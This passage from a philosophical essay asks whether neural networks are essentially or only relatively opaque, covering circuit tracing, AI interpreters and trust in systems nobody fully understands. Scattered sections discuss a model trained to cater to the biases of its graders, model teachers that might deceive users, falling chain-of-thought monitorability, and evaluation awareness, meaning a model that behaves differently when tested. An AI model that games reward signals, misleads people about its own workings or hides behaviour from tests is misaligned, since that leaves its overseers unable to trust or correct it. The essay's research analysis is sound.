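To measure this problem, the researchers made the same changes to the corrected replacement and to the original model. One layer later, the effects on the two were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The strength of influence between pairs of features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 (where 1 means identical orderings) with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a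 good source of hypotheses, but the hypotheses still need to be tested.

Most of these faults come from choices in the method, such as freezing attention to simplify the calculations. The researchers expect better tools to replace transcoders, and others can work on this too, since Anthropic released software in May 2025 that makes such graphs for open-weight models. Enlarging the transcoders may not be enough. Larger ones imitated the activations more accurately, but their features were more specialised and their responses to experimental changes matched the original model's slightly less well.

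Lindsey and colleagues also report that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple prompts. If so, the difficulty lies in Haiku itself and is an obstacle for any method, so better tools might not remove it. It may be less serious than it sounds, because many nodes do something obvious. When Haiku adds numbers, for example, a large share of the nodes only register that the text contains numbers. A person can skip these, as long as nothing important is among them.

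### A global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked which parts of a model's activity could be put into words at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is automatic and unconscious, while a small part becomes available to the whole system. People can report that part, hold it in mind and reason with it.

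The researchers looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, in this case of how much a small increase in each activation changes what the model later writes. The lens averages these effects over many contexts, so effects that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out. Suppose that increasing the activations in one direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in three texts, and changes the score of "legs" by 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.1, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

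The directions that the lens picks out make up what the researchers call the J-space. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, reports their main result, that the J-space has all five properties they looked for in a workspace. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary at Anthropic's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe the J-space as lying in a band of the model's middle layers.

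The result doesn't settle whether any of this amounts to consciousness, but it is encouraging about opacity because it suggests that the material a model uses for flexible reasoning is also the easiest for researchers to put into words. An inspector could read the J-space first instead of sorting through 30 million features.

But the lens is built to find only activations that push the model towards particular words. If a model used concepts that have no word, they might not appear in the J-space, however important they were. And a list of the words that a model is close to producing doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

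The comparison with the brain can also wrongly suggest that researchers cannot study what lies outside the J-space, when it is only harder to read. People have no access to processing outside the workspace in their own brains, but neuroscientists can still study it. Similarly, a model may be unable to report how it adds 36 and 59, but researchers who have every activation can find out.

### Complete understanding or enough for the task

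Interpretability researchers disagree about what to aim for. Some want a complete account of how a model works, a goal they call ambitious interpretability. Others want explanations that are good enough for a particular task, such as detecting deception, and call this pragmatic interpretability.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from the ambitious aim of complete reverse engineering to a pragmatic one, because progress had been disappointing. The team now preferred to pick a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and use the simplest method that worked. Leo Gao, who had studied weight-sparse models at OpenAI, soon defended the ambitious aim, citing the small, well-tested circuits in those models as progress.

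One of Anthropic's experiments shows why pragmatism is attractive. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit of catering to odd biases in the programs that scored its answers. One such bias was to favour recipes that included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". According to the graph, this answer came mostly from features for ordinary cooking and only weakly from the features that represent the biases. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who only wanted to correct the model could have stopped there, without knowing why it had come to associate chocolate with recipes in general.

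The best argument for seeking more complete explanations is that partial ones can miss dangers nobody has found yet. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily miss the computation that mattered. A pragmatic tool that catches known kinds of deception has the same weakness. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous requires something much closer to a complete account.

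"Complete" is hard to define, though. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg, Anders Søgaard and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that every network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the best choice depends on what they want to know. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

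They are probably right that there need not be a single best division, but this doesn't settle the dispute in favour of pragmatism. A complete account could use several overlapping descriptions, as biology does, and still explain every important behaviour.

### Which success would show that opacity is relative

Achieving a practical goal with a model often shows little about how opaque the model is. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, engineers might reliably detect or prevent a model's lies without knowing how it produces them, which would make the model safer without making it less opaque.

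A pragmatic explanation can still remove the opacity of one behaviour, because the question determines which elements are epistemically relevant. Researchers can now explain much of why Haiku's line ended in "rabbit", though not why it didn't end in "habit". Two years of better tools made this partial answer possible, which they could not have done if the opacity had been essential.

If people had a complete account of even one large model that they could follow and check, the claim that all large networks are essentially opaque would be false. A method that could explain any behaviour somebody else picked would also be enough for a defender of relative opacity, because no part of the model would then be out of reach, even if nobody ever combined all the explanations.

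Circuit tracing partially explains the model's behaviour on perhaps a quarter of the prompts its developers tried. They labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which is a good precaution, but they didn't register their hypotheses in advance. In a fairer test, outsiders would draw prompts at random and the researchers would predict the result of each experiment before running it. If the success rate rose over the years as models became more capable, that would be good evidence that opacity is relative. If it stopped rising while the tools kept improving, the case for essential opacity would be stronger.

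Google DeepMind's change of aim is not that kind of evidence. The team decided where its limited effort would do the most good, and people can have good reasons to abandon a project that is merely slow.

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They attribute the gap to methods lagging behind rapidly improving models, which fits the view that opacity is relative. The lag does not imply that the methods will catch up, however, and Barez and colleagues warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Opacity could be relative and still never go away if developers kept replacing each model before anyone understood it.

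## AI systems as interpreters of stronger AI systems

Tracing the circuits behind a single 500-token reply could take a person months, so researchers have started giving this work to other AI models. If the models do it well, people might understand systems they could never have analyzed on their own. But the explaining model is itself a large network that nobody fully understands, so people may only be replacing one opaque system with another.

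### From labelling neurons to running experiments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Their method has three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on every token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words that introduce a comparison".
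2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. A program scores the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations. The score is roughly the correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "like" in "runs like a deer", and 0 on every other word, including "like" in "I like hot tea". The explanation "the word *like*" predicts 8 both times. It scores a perfect 1 on the first phrase alone, but about 0.65 on the two phrases together. An explanation that is too broad can therefore score highly if most of the test passages activate the neuron. Leo Gao was the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

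OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to its summary, just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. More capable explainer models got higher scores, but even GPT-4 did worse than people, and the method worked badly on larger models. A high score is also weak evidence of what a neuron is for. A neuron that is active on full stops might count sentences or make the next word start with a capital letter.

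Labelling features soon became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the same rate, labelling all 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $26,000, so the price does not prevent people from labelling a large model's features.

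Researchers then let the explaining model choose its own experiments on other systems. MIT's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an early example, an "automated interpretability agent" built from a language model. Researchers can now test such agents on networks whose workings they already know.

### How often the agents are right

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 84 small transformers that do simple tasks such as counting and sorting. People wrote a program for each task, a compiler turned it into a transformer, and further training made the weights look more natural without changing what each part does. The researchers could therefore check explanations of each transformer against a known correct one.

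The researchers told the agent which parts of the network mattered. For each part, the agent looked at the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the proposal by changing the part. If the test contradicted the proposal, the agent made another proposal. Finally, it assigned each part to one of five categories, described the part in words, and said what the whole network did. The researchers tried four models in the agent. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade.

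| Model running the agent | Right category | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right account of the task | Code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

These results are good, but not as good as they look. Putting every part in the most common category would get 44% right. The agent also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, so it might have guessed the task without understanding any of the parts. The descriptions are the better test of understanding. A partly correct description earned 0.5, and even the best agents typically scored only a little higher. The agents did rather well on a natural case, ten parts of Llama 3 8B that add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained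 six correctly and three partly.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, graded an agent against published human explanations and found that this method can overrate or underrate it. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, seemed competitive with the experts on six circuits. But when asked about the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to", the model listed the attention heads by number and described their jobs from memory, before running any experiments. GPT-5, which they used as the judge, also showed signs of remembering that circuit.

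To test whether the agent was answering only from memory, the researchers mixed scrambled results into its evidence. Its accuracy barely fell until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, and then it dropped sharply. So the agent did use the evidence, although it may have relied on memory when the evidence was less heavily scrambled.

The experts were sometimes wrong too. An earlier study had labelled one head in a small model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before. Haklay's group found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published label would have lost marks.

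They therefore tried a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers used this to score how well an agent had grouped the heads, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the circuit that names who gets the drink, random groups scored −0.28, the human experts' groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test doesn't check the agent's labels for the groups, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent.

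### Reading the weights as text

On 2 November 2026, the MIT doctoral student Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could identify what a small network did from its weights alone. Inc. Russia lists four games whose networks Astra identified this way: Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway. Astra also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often got stuck in loops and never finished its answers. Changing 0.016% of Qwen's weights raised its score on 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The gain came mostly from stopping the loops, not from new mathematical knowledge, and a similar attempt on another small model, Gemma 3 270M, made no real difference.

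Other researchers checked the claim within weeks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the product of a three-day sprint, confirmed the main points but found that the networks Astra writes are "programs in disguise". Two models turned Astra's Breakout network back into Python code that played exactly the same games. On recognising handwritten digits, where there is no program to copy into the weights, Astra's network did worse than simply comparing each image with a template. Models that tried to analyse small language models from the weights alone relied on rules of thumb and made little progress.

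Some of the apparent insight may come from clues other than the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Fazl Barez, whose survey of the field described the interpretability gap, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra's ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. He thinks a comprehensive understanding of frontier models is still a long way off.

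In all these studies, the interpreter was far more capable than the network it interpreted. GPT-4 explained GPT-2, and Astra interpreted networks thousands of times smaller than itself. These studies don't show that a model could explain one as capable as itself, let alone a stronger one.

### The regress argument

*FIND* (2023), a benchmark for automated explanation, contains the seed of a more general objection. *FIND* (2023) warns that the models now doing the explaining "are themselves uninterpretable", so people need outside checks on their work. A pessimist can turn this into an argument that AI help could never make a superhuman system transparent:

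1. Only a system about as capable as a superhuman AI could explain it.
2. People would find that interpreter as opaque as the system it explained.
3. People can trust an explanation only as far as they trust whatever produced it.
4. So an AI interpreter moves the problem of trust without solving it.

A second interpreter could explain the first, but the same argument would apply to it, and so on without end.

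An interpreter may not need to be as capable as its subject, because explaining a skill is different from having it. A sports doctor can find out why a sprinter is limping without being able to run fast, and the procedure that found new chess concepts in AlphaZero was an optimisation method with no chess knowledge of its own. There is some evidence that the interpreter's ability matters, though. Stronger models wrote better explanations of GPT-2's neurons, and the descriptions from Qwen3-Coder, the weakest model in Khan's test, were less than half as good as the best.

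An investigator also has advantages over the system she studies, because she can pause it, rerun it and change one part at a time. Similarly, an average chess player who may take back any move can often beat a much better one. The work can also be divided so that, even if a network has a billion features, an interpreter only needs to understand one feature or connection at a time, which a modest model may be able to do. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog that he got Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model running on his laptop, to repeat one of Astra's feats of reading weights (Willison, 2026).

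The division of labour helps least where a feature represents a concept the interpreter lacks. A weaker model could still record when the feature is active and what changes when someone removes it, but it might be unable to explain correctly what the feature means. The claim that interpreters need comparable ability is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it may be right about the parts of a system that make it superhuman.

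A large language model used as an interpreter is, for now, itself opaque. But some interpretation tools are ordinary mathematics. The Fourier transform that revealed the circles in the addition network is completely transparent and has no motives. A narrow network trained only to label features is opaque, but it has less opportunity to mislead people than a general system that can work out how they will use the labels. Opaque interpreters seem hardest to avoid at the last step, turning a pattern of numbers into a sentence.

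The regress argument is weakest where it assumes that people can trust an explanation no further than its source. Someone who is told that 8,051 is 83 × 97 can check by multiplying, regardless of where the answer came from, and checking is much faster than finding the factors. Explanations of networks sometimes work the same way. An exhaustive search for a small circuit could take impractically long, but testing a proposed one takes a single run. If an interpreter predicts that suppressing one feature will make the network end a poem in "habit", a person can test this by suppressing the feature and reading the poem.

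Checking a hypothesis can be harder than proposing one. Khan's group found that the stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but then failed to test them properly. Some of their code crashed and some of their plans were incomplete, so a wrong hypothesis might have survived. People who rely on an AI interpreter have to judge whether its tests could have caught a mistake. That is easier than inventing the tests, but it takes skill, and judging millions of tests would take a lot of time.

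One experiment can test an AI interpreter's claim that a particular feature caused a particular answer. But the claim that nothing in a network will ever make it deceive its users covers every possible input, so no list of successful experiments would prove it. The interpreter might have left something out, and a person would have nothing to test. The regress argument is therefore weak against explanations of particular behaviours but quite strong against general assurances of safety, which are what a safety inspector most wants.

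One proposal for stopping the regress is a chain in which each system explains one slightly stronger than itself, and people check the weakest. But errors build up along the chain. If each of ten links is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. Independent errors would let people catch mistakes by asking several interpreters the same question. But models trained on similar text may share their mistakes, just as Claude and GPT-5 had both memorized the same published circuit, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models with independent errors.

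### Understanding, verification and testimony

Whether AI help removes opacity depends on what people have at the end of the process. They could end up in three quite different positions:

| What people end up with | Example | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The circles in the addition network, which anyone can follow with school trigonometry | Perhaps some details |
| A verified claim that they don't understand | A theorem with a proof that a computer has checked and nobody has followed | The reason it is true |
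| Testimony | One model's report that another model is safe | Any check apart from the reporter's past record |

A large example of the middle position came from mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

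Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a fairly small program that people wrote and understand checks each one. The regress stops there because the checker is far simpler than the model, and nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the proof. Someone still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and make sure it means what the manuscript claims. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal check can't show that a result is new or important.

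Only about 42% of the main results had a formal version when Techno-Science reported on them. For the others, readers had the manuscripts, which a specialist could work through. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A reader who had accepted one of the withdrawn results because OpenAI published it was relying on testimony. The same manuscript can therefore give an understanding of the result to a specialist who follows the argument, a verified claim to someone who sees only the Lean check, and testimony to everyone else.

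Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) notes that people may take far longer to check the proofs than the model took to write them. This is the reverse of the factoring example, and shows that a proof can be easy for a machine to check but slow for a person to understand. OpenAI seems to recognise the difference, since it plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results. To make one result easier to read, a person also edited its write-up. That result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

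Anyone can study a proof that nobody yet understands, and mathematicians often find a simpler argument once they know that a theorem is true, so the proof's opacity seems relative. A network's opacity could also turn out to be relative if an AI interpreter produced a verified account of one of its behaviours and people spent years learning to follow it.

Lean can only check proofs of statements with an exact meaning, and most of what people want to know about a network can't yet be stated exactly. Researchers can state exactly that a network finds the larger of two numbers at least 99% of the time, and in small cases they can prove it. Nobody can yet write "this model is honest" as a formula about its weights. Until someone can, most AI-written explanations of large models will have to rely on experiments, which support a claim without proving it.

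Even a proof that a certain model would never output a certain password need not tell engineers anything about how the model works.

### Is X still a human being?

Humphreys defined a process as opaque to an agent X if X doesn't know all of the process's relevant elements. So when a person works with an AI interpreter, it matters whether X is the person alone or the person and the interpreter together.

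Counting the machine as part of X removes the opacity too easily. If X can include anything a person uses, someone who owns a copy of a language model could include the model itself. This enlarged X would contain every weight and carry out every step, but the owner would understand the model's answers no better than before. Paul Teller's view that Appel and Haken surveyed their proof with the help of a computer is much more reasonable, because they had designed the procedure and knew what the computer was doing for them.

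On the other hand, X doesn't have to hold all the knowledge alone. An airliner isn't opaque to the engineers who built it, because for each part, at least one of them can explain it to the others, who can ask probing questions.

An AI interpreter could play the same role if it could explain any part of a network on request, in terms that a person could follow and check. The network would still be essentially opaque to her under Humphreys' definition, since she could never know all of its elements at once. But she could find out why it gave any answer that worried her. The opacity that matters therefore seems to be gone, even though X in the definition is still a human being.

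An interpreter might be able to answer questions about a network but unable to explain the reasons to people, perhaps because they involve concepts that no human could learn. People could then use the interpreter to make good predictions about the network, but only the interpreter would understand it, if anything did. The network would still be opaque to people, even if it were transparent to the interpreter.

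We can test whether an interpreter has passed its understanding of a network on to a person by having her predict how the network will respond to new inputs, or to the removal of some part, without consulting the interpreter again. She can keep her notes and a calculator, because she understands how they help her. If her predictions are no better than before she used the interpreter, she has not gained its understanding.

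### Models that teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should act as a teacher, helping its user better understand how the model works. It would hold a long conversation with the user, keep track of what they know and misunderstand, and choose its explanations accordingly.

Kim and colleagues base their example on the chess experiment, in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves without any explanation. A chess program that could talk might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then set puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, answer questions, and build up to a concept that has no human name. Kim and colleagues take the idea of such puzzles from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most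 from tasks they can manage only with guidance. A tutor like this might well have taught the grandmasters more, but Kim and colleagues have not tested it.

The obvious objection is that the teacher may mislead, even without intending to, because a model's description of its own workings can be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools, but its circuits had computed the sum differently.

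Training could make a model's explanations more misleading. If developers reward a model when its users feel that they understand, a simple false explanation may earn more reward than a complicated true one. A model that tracks what each user doesn't know can also predict which mistakes that user wouldn't notice. This would be useful for teaching the user and even more useful for deceiving them.

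Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and that methods which inspect the network directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", where researchers would question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, somewhat as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with whatever the experiments revealed.

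This safeguard is sensible because it restores a check that doesn't depend on the teacher's word. Researchers could also separate the two roles by having one model explain another while people run the experiments. Either way, they should judge the lessons by whether the students can then predict the network's behaviour, not by whether the students found them clear. Even then, a teacher could pass every test the students thought of and still be wrong about a behaviour they didn't test.

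## What each view predicts for advanced AI

Essential and relative opacity are claims about what people could ever know, so neither view predicts what researchers will be able to explain by a particular year. If researchers still can't explain a model in 2030, someone who thinks its opacity is relative can say that they need more time. If they succeed, someone who believes in essential opacity can say that the truly opaque systems haven't been built yet. Either result would be weak evidence against a view unless its proponents had said in advance what they expected to see.

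Both views make predictions about advanced AI if we assume that people keep working on explaining neural networks and that their tools keep improving. Essential opacity then predicts a ceiling, so explanations of a large model would improve up to a point that no later tool could pass. Relative opacity predicts no such ceiling. A third position, close to Greif's, is that opacity is a matter of degree and purpose. It predicts that progress will depend on the question, so people might learn to explain almost any single answer a model gives and still be unable to promise that it will never do something terrible.

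### A model that stands still

Testing the latest tools on the latest models can't show which of these views is right. Suppose researchers could explain a quarter of what this year's best model does, and a quarter of what next year's does. They might have reached a limit on what can be explained, or their tools might be improving as fast as the models.

A better test would keep the model fixed. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers could return to it every year with new tools and the same prompts, preferably chosen at random by outsiders. The share they can explain should keep rising if the model's opacity is relative, and level off well below 100% if it is essential, even as the same tools get better on small networks. Testing each year's newest model would address the more urgent question of whether people understand the systems they are using.

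| What to measure | If opacity is essential | If it is relative | If it depends on degree and purpose | Evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviour explained | Levels off on a fixed model | Keeps rising on a fixed model | Rises for single answers, stays low for general assurances | About a quarter of prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku; one reading, so no trend |
| Cost per explanation | Machines get cheaper, but people need ever more time to follow the result | Falls for machines and people | Falls for routine questions only | One to two hours of a trained person's time per graph, before any checks; no trend |
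| Transfer to the next generation | Methods stop working above some level of ability | Methods carry over after adjustment | Methods carry over for familiar behaviour and fail on the newest skills | Similar tools work on small and mid-sized models, without like-for-like success rates |
| Price of training for readability | Grows until readable models can't keep up | Shrinks as methods improve | Depends on how much of the model has to be readable | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, estimated from small models; no trend |

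Another number for the first row measures something slightly different, the share of a model's features that researchers have found. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would be about 3%, or about 1% if we count only the twelve million interpretable features that Adler and Shavit mention. Nobody knows the true total, and because a model uses common features far more often than rare ones, 3% of the features could account for much more than 3% of the behaviour.

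At EleutherAI's rate, labelling a billion features would cost about $870,000, which a company that trains such models could easily afford, so the cost of labelling won't decide the second row. Working out how the features combine and checking the result is harder. A defender of essential opacity should expect this work to get harder still as models improve, even with AI interpreters doing most of it, because a person still has to follow the explanation.

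Interpretability methods have transferred between models much better than their results have, since each model needs its own dictionary of features. This fits the relative view and the third view about equally well. The essential view would gain support if a method that worked on several generations of models failed on the next and nobody could repair it.

Weight-sparse training currently takes much more compute than ordinary training, which looks bad for the relative view. But we should expect a new method to be inefficient in its first few years. It would be more useful to measure this gap for a much larger model, or for the same model after several years of improvements to the method.

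### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many recent chatbots write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can read this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. Reading it is by far the easiest way to learn something about how a model reached an answer, because nobody has to look inside the network.

A chain of thought also offers a different kind of transparency from any of Creel's three. It is closest to run transparency, because it resembles a log of one run. But an engineer chooses what a log records, and the logging program reliably records it. A language model produces each word of its reasoning with the same unexplained arithmetic that produces its answer, and nothing guarantees that the words accurately describe that arithmetic.

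Still, the text can help produce the answer, because the model takes it as input when computing the words that follow. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then adds them to get 4,042. A researcher could change the 282 to 292 and let the model continue. If it now answers 4,052, it was using what it had written. If it still answers 4,042, it may have already computed the answer or corrected the error. Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59, by contrast, came after the answer and so played no part in producing it.

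Written reasoning is therefore most revealing when a model can't do a task without it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, 2026) studies how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write in their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text reasoned better without writing, as did models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control. The paper describes both quantities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

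The trend may have already started. In September 2026, OpenAI said, as quoted by Gizmodo, that monitors could learn substantially less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models.

This isn't evidence that opacity is essential, because developers have the same access to such a model's weights and activations as before, and the decline seems to depend partly on how they choose to train it. But the decline removes some of the easiest evidence, so developers have to rely more on slower methods such as circuit tracing.

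### Trust without understanding

If the opacity of large models is essential, people will have to decide whether to rely on systems that they can't understand. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain how this could be reasonable for computer simulations. They start from the sceptical worry that if a scientist may believe a result only after surveying every step that led to it, and nobody can survey every step of a large simulation, nobody should believe the results of one.

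Their answer is to drop the demand for a survey, using an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman called process reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was just luck. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works. In computational reliabilism, the process is a computation:

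- A person S is justified in believing a result *p* if S's belief in *p* comes from a reliable computation *m*.

Goldman's version doesn't require S to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they list four places to find them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match measurements.
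- **Robustness.** Scientists can check whether models built in different ways agree. One comparison set a simulation of individual Italians in an epidemic against a model of whole populations.
- **History.** Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop ones that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source when it stands alone.

They admit that each of these methods has to be reliable too, and that they can't say where the chain ends. AI interpreters that explain one another lead to a similar regress.

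The account has to be modified to fit neural networks, because a language model has no equations to verify it against. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the view to networks and adds that accuracy isn't enough to justify believing a network's results. Durán's example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time on their photographs. Durán argues that this didn't justify believing its verdicts, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that the network ignored. He wants scientists to check a system's results against the rest of what they know and to debate them in public.

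Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism leaves open how often a system has to be right. They think the answer depends on what is at stake, and that the person using the system matters too. If a police robot searching a suspected bomb laboratory labels something "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain, while someone who knows the robot's limits will look again. The same output can be part of a reliable process for one person but not for the other.

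### Old tests and new conditions

The main objection to relying on tests is that past reliability is weak evidence of reliability in new conditions. Even in familiar conditions, tests can rule out only fairly common failures. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and testers try *n* inputs at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be fairly confident that the model fails less than 0.03% of the time. If the model has a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300 failures a day.

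This calculation assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that standard statistical theory offers no guarantee when inputs come from a different source. For example, COVID-19 mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer predicted it well, so a program that once diagnosed it accurately could have become unreliable without any change to its code.

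Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that opacity makes this problem worse. Training often yields many networks that score equally well on tests but behave differently in real use. Scientists can judge where a model they understand will break down by looking at how it represents its subject, but if a network is opaque, they can't tell which of the many they have. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks, but not by a track record alone.

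Durán has a partial reply, since he defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, not just a record of past successes. He also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. However, someone has to know the appropriate range. Doctors can at least list the countries and types of patient for a cancer program, but nobody has such a list for an AI system that can do things no earlier system could.

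Tests may also differ from real use in a way that more testing won't fix. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could pass all 10,000 of them, and we couldn't use the calculation above to predict how it behaves elsewhere.

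If opacity is essential, tested reliability is a reasonable basis for trust in settled conditions but a poor one for the most capable systems. People could still use such systems where they can check each result separately, as with a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Duede notes that opacity then doesn't affect whether to believe the result. People would have much less reason to let the systems act alone in untested situations.

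### If understanding comes too late

If opacity is relative, the practical question is whether people will understand advanced AI in time. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. His long-term hope is for something like a brain scan that would reveal an AI's tendencies to lie or seek power, and in 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it is most needed, unless it came earlier than he expected. He suggested that democracies could use a technological lead over China to give interpretability more time, but he put that lead at one or two years.

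Amodei also set Anthropic the nearer-term goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave no figure for "reliably" or "most", so people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the goal. In an early exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew beforehand that the model had a fault.

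As of late 2026, any demanding version of the goal looks distant, given the limits of circuit tracing. Anthropic's main result on the J-space doesn't show how many problems an inspector would catch. A looser version, in which the tools reliably catch most problems of known kinds, seems more achievable.

Meeting the goal wouldn't show that opacity is relative, because people can detect a problem without understanding it. They might trust the detector only because of its track record, and the objections to computational reliabilism would then apply to the detector too.

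The views have different implications for delaying the release of a powerful model. If opacity is relative, a two-year delay gives researchers more time to explain the model, and the case for waiting depends on how fast they are progressing. If opacity is essential, the delay could allow more tests and better safeguards, but waiting for an explanation would be pointless. On the third view, the need for an explanation depends on what the model is for. A company could use a model to sort its email without the explanation a government would want before letting the same model run a power grid.
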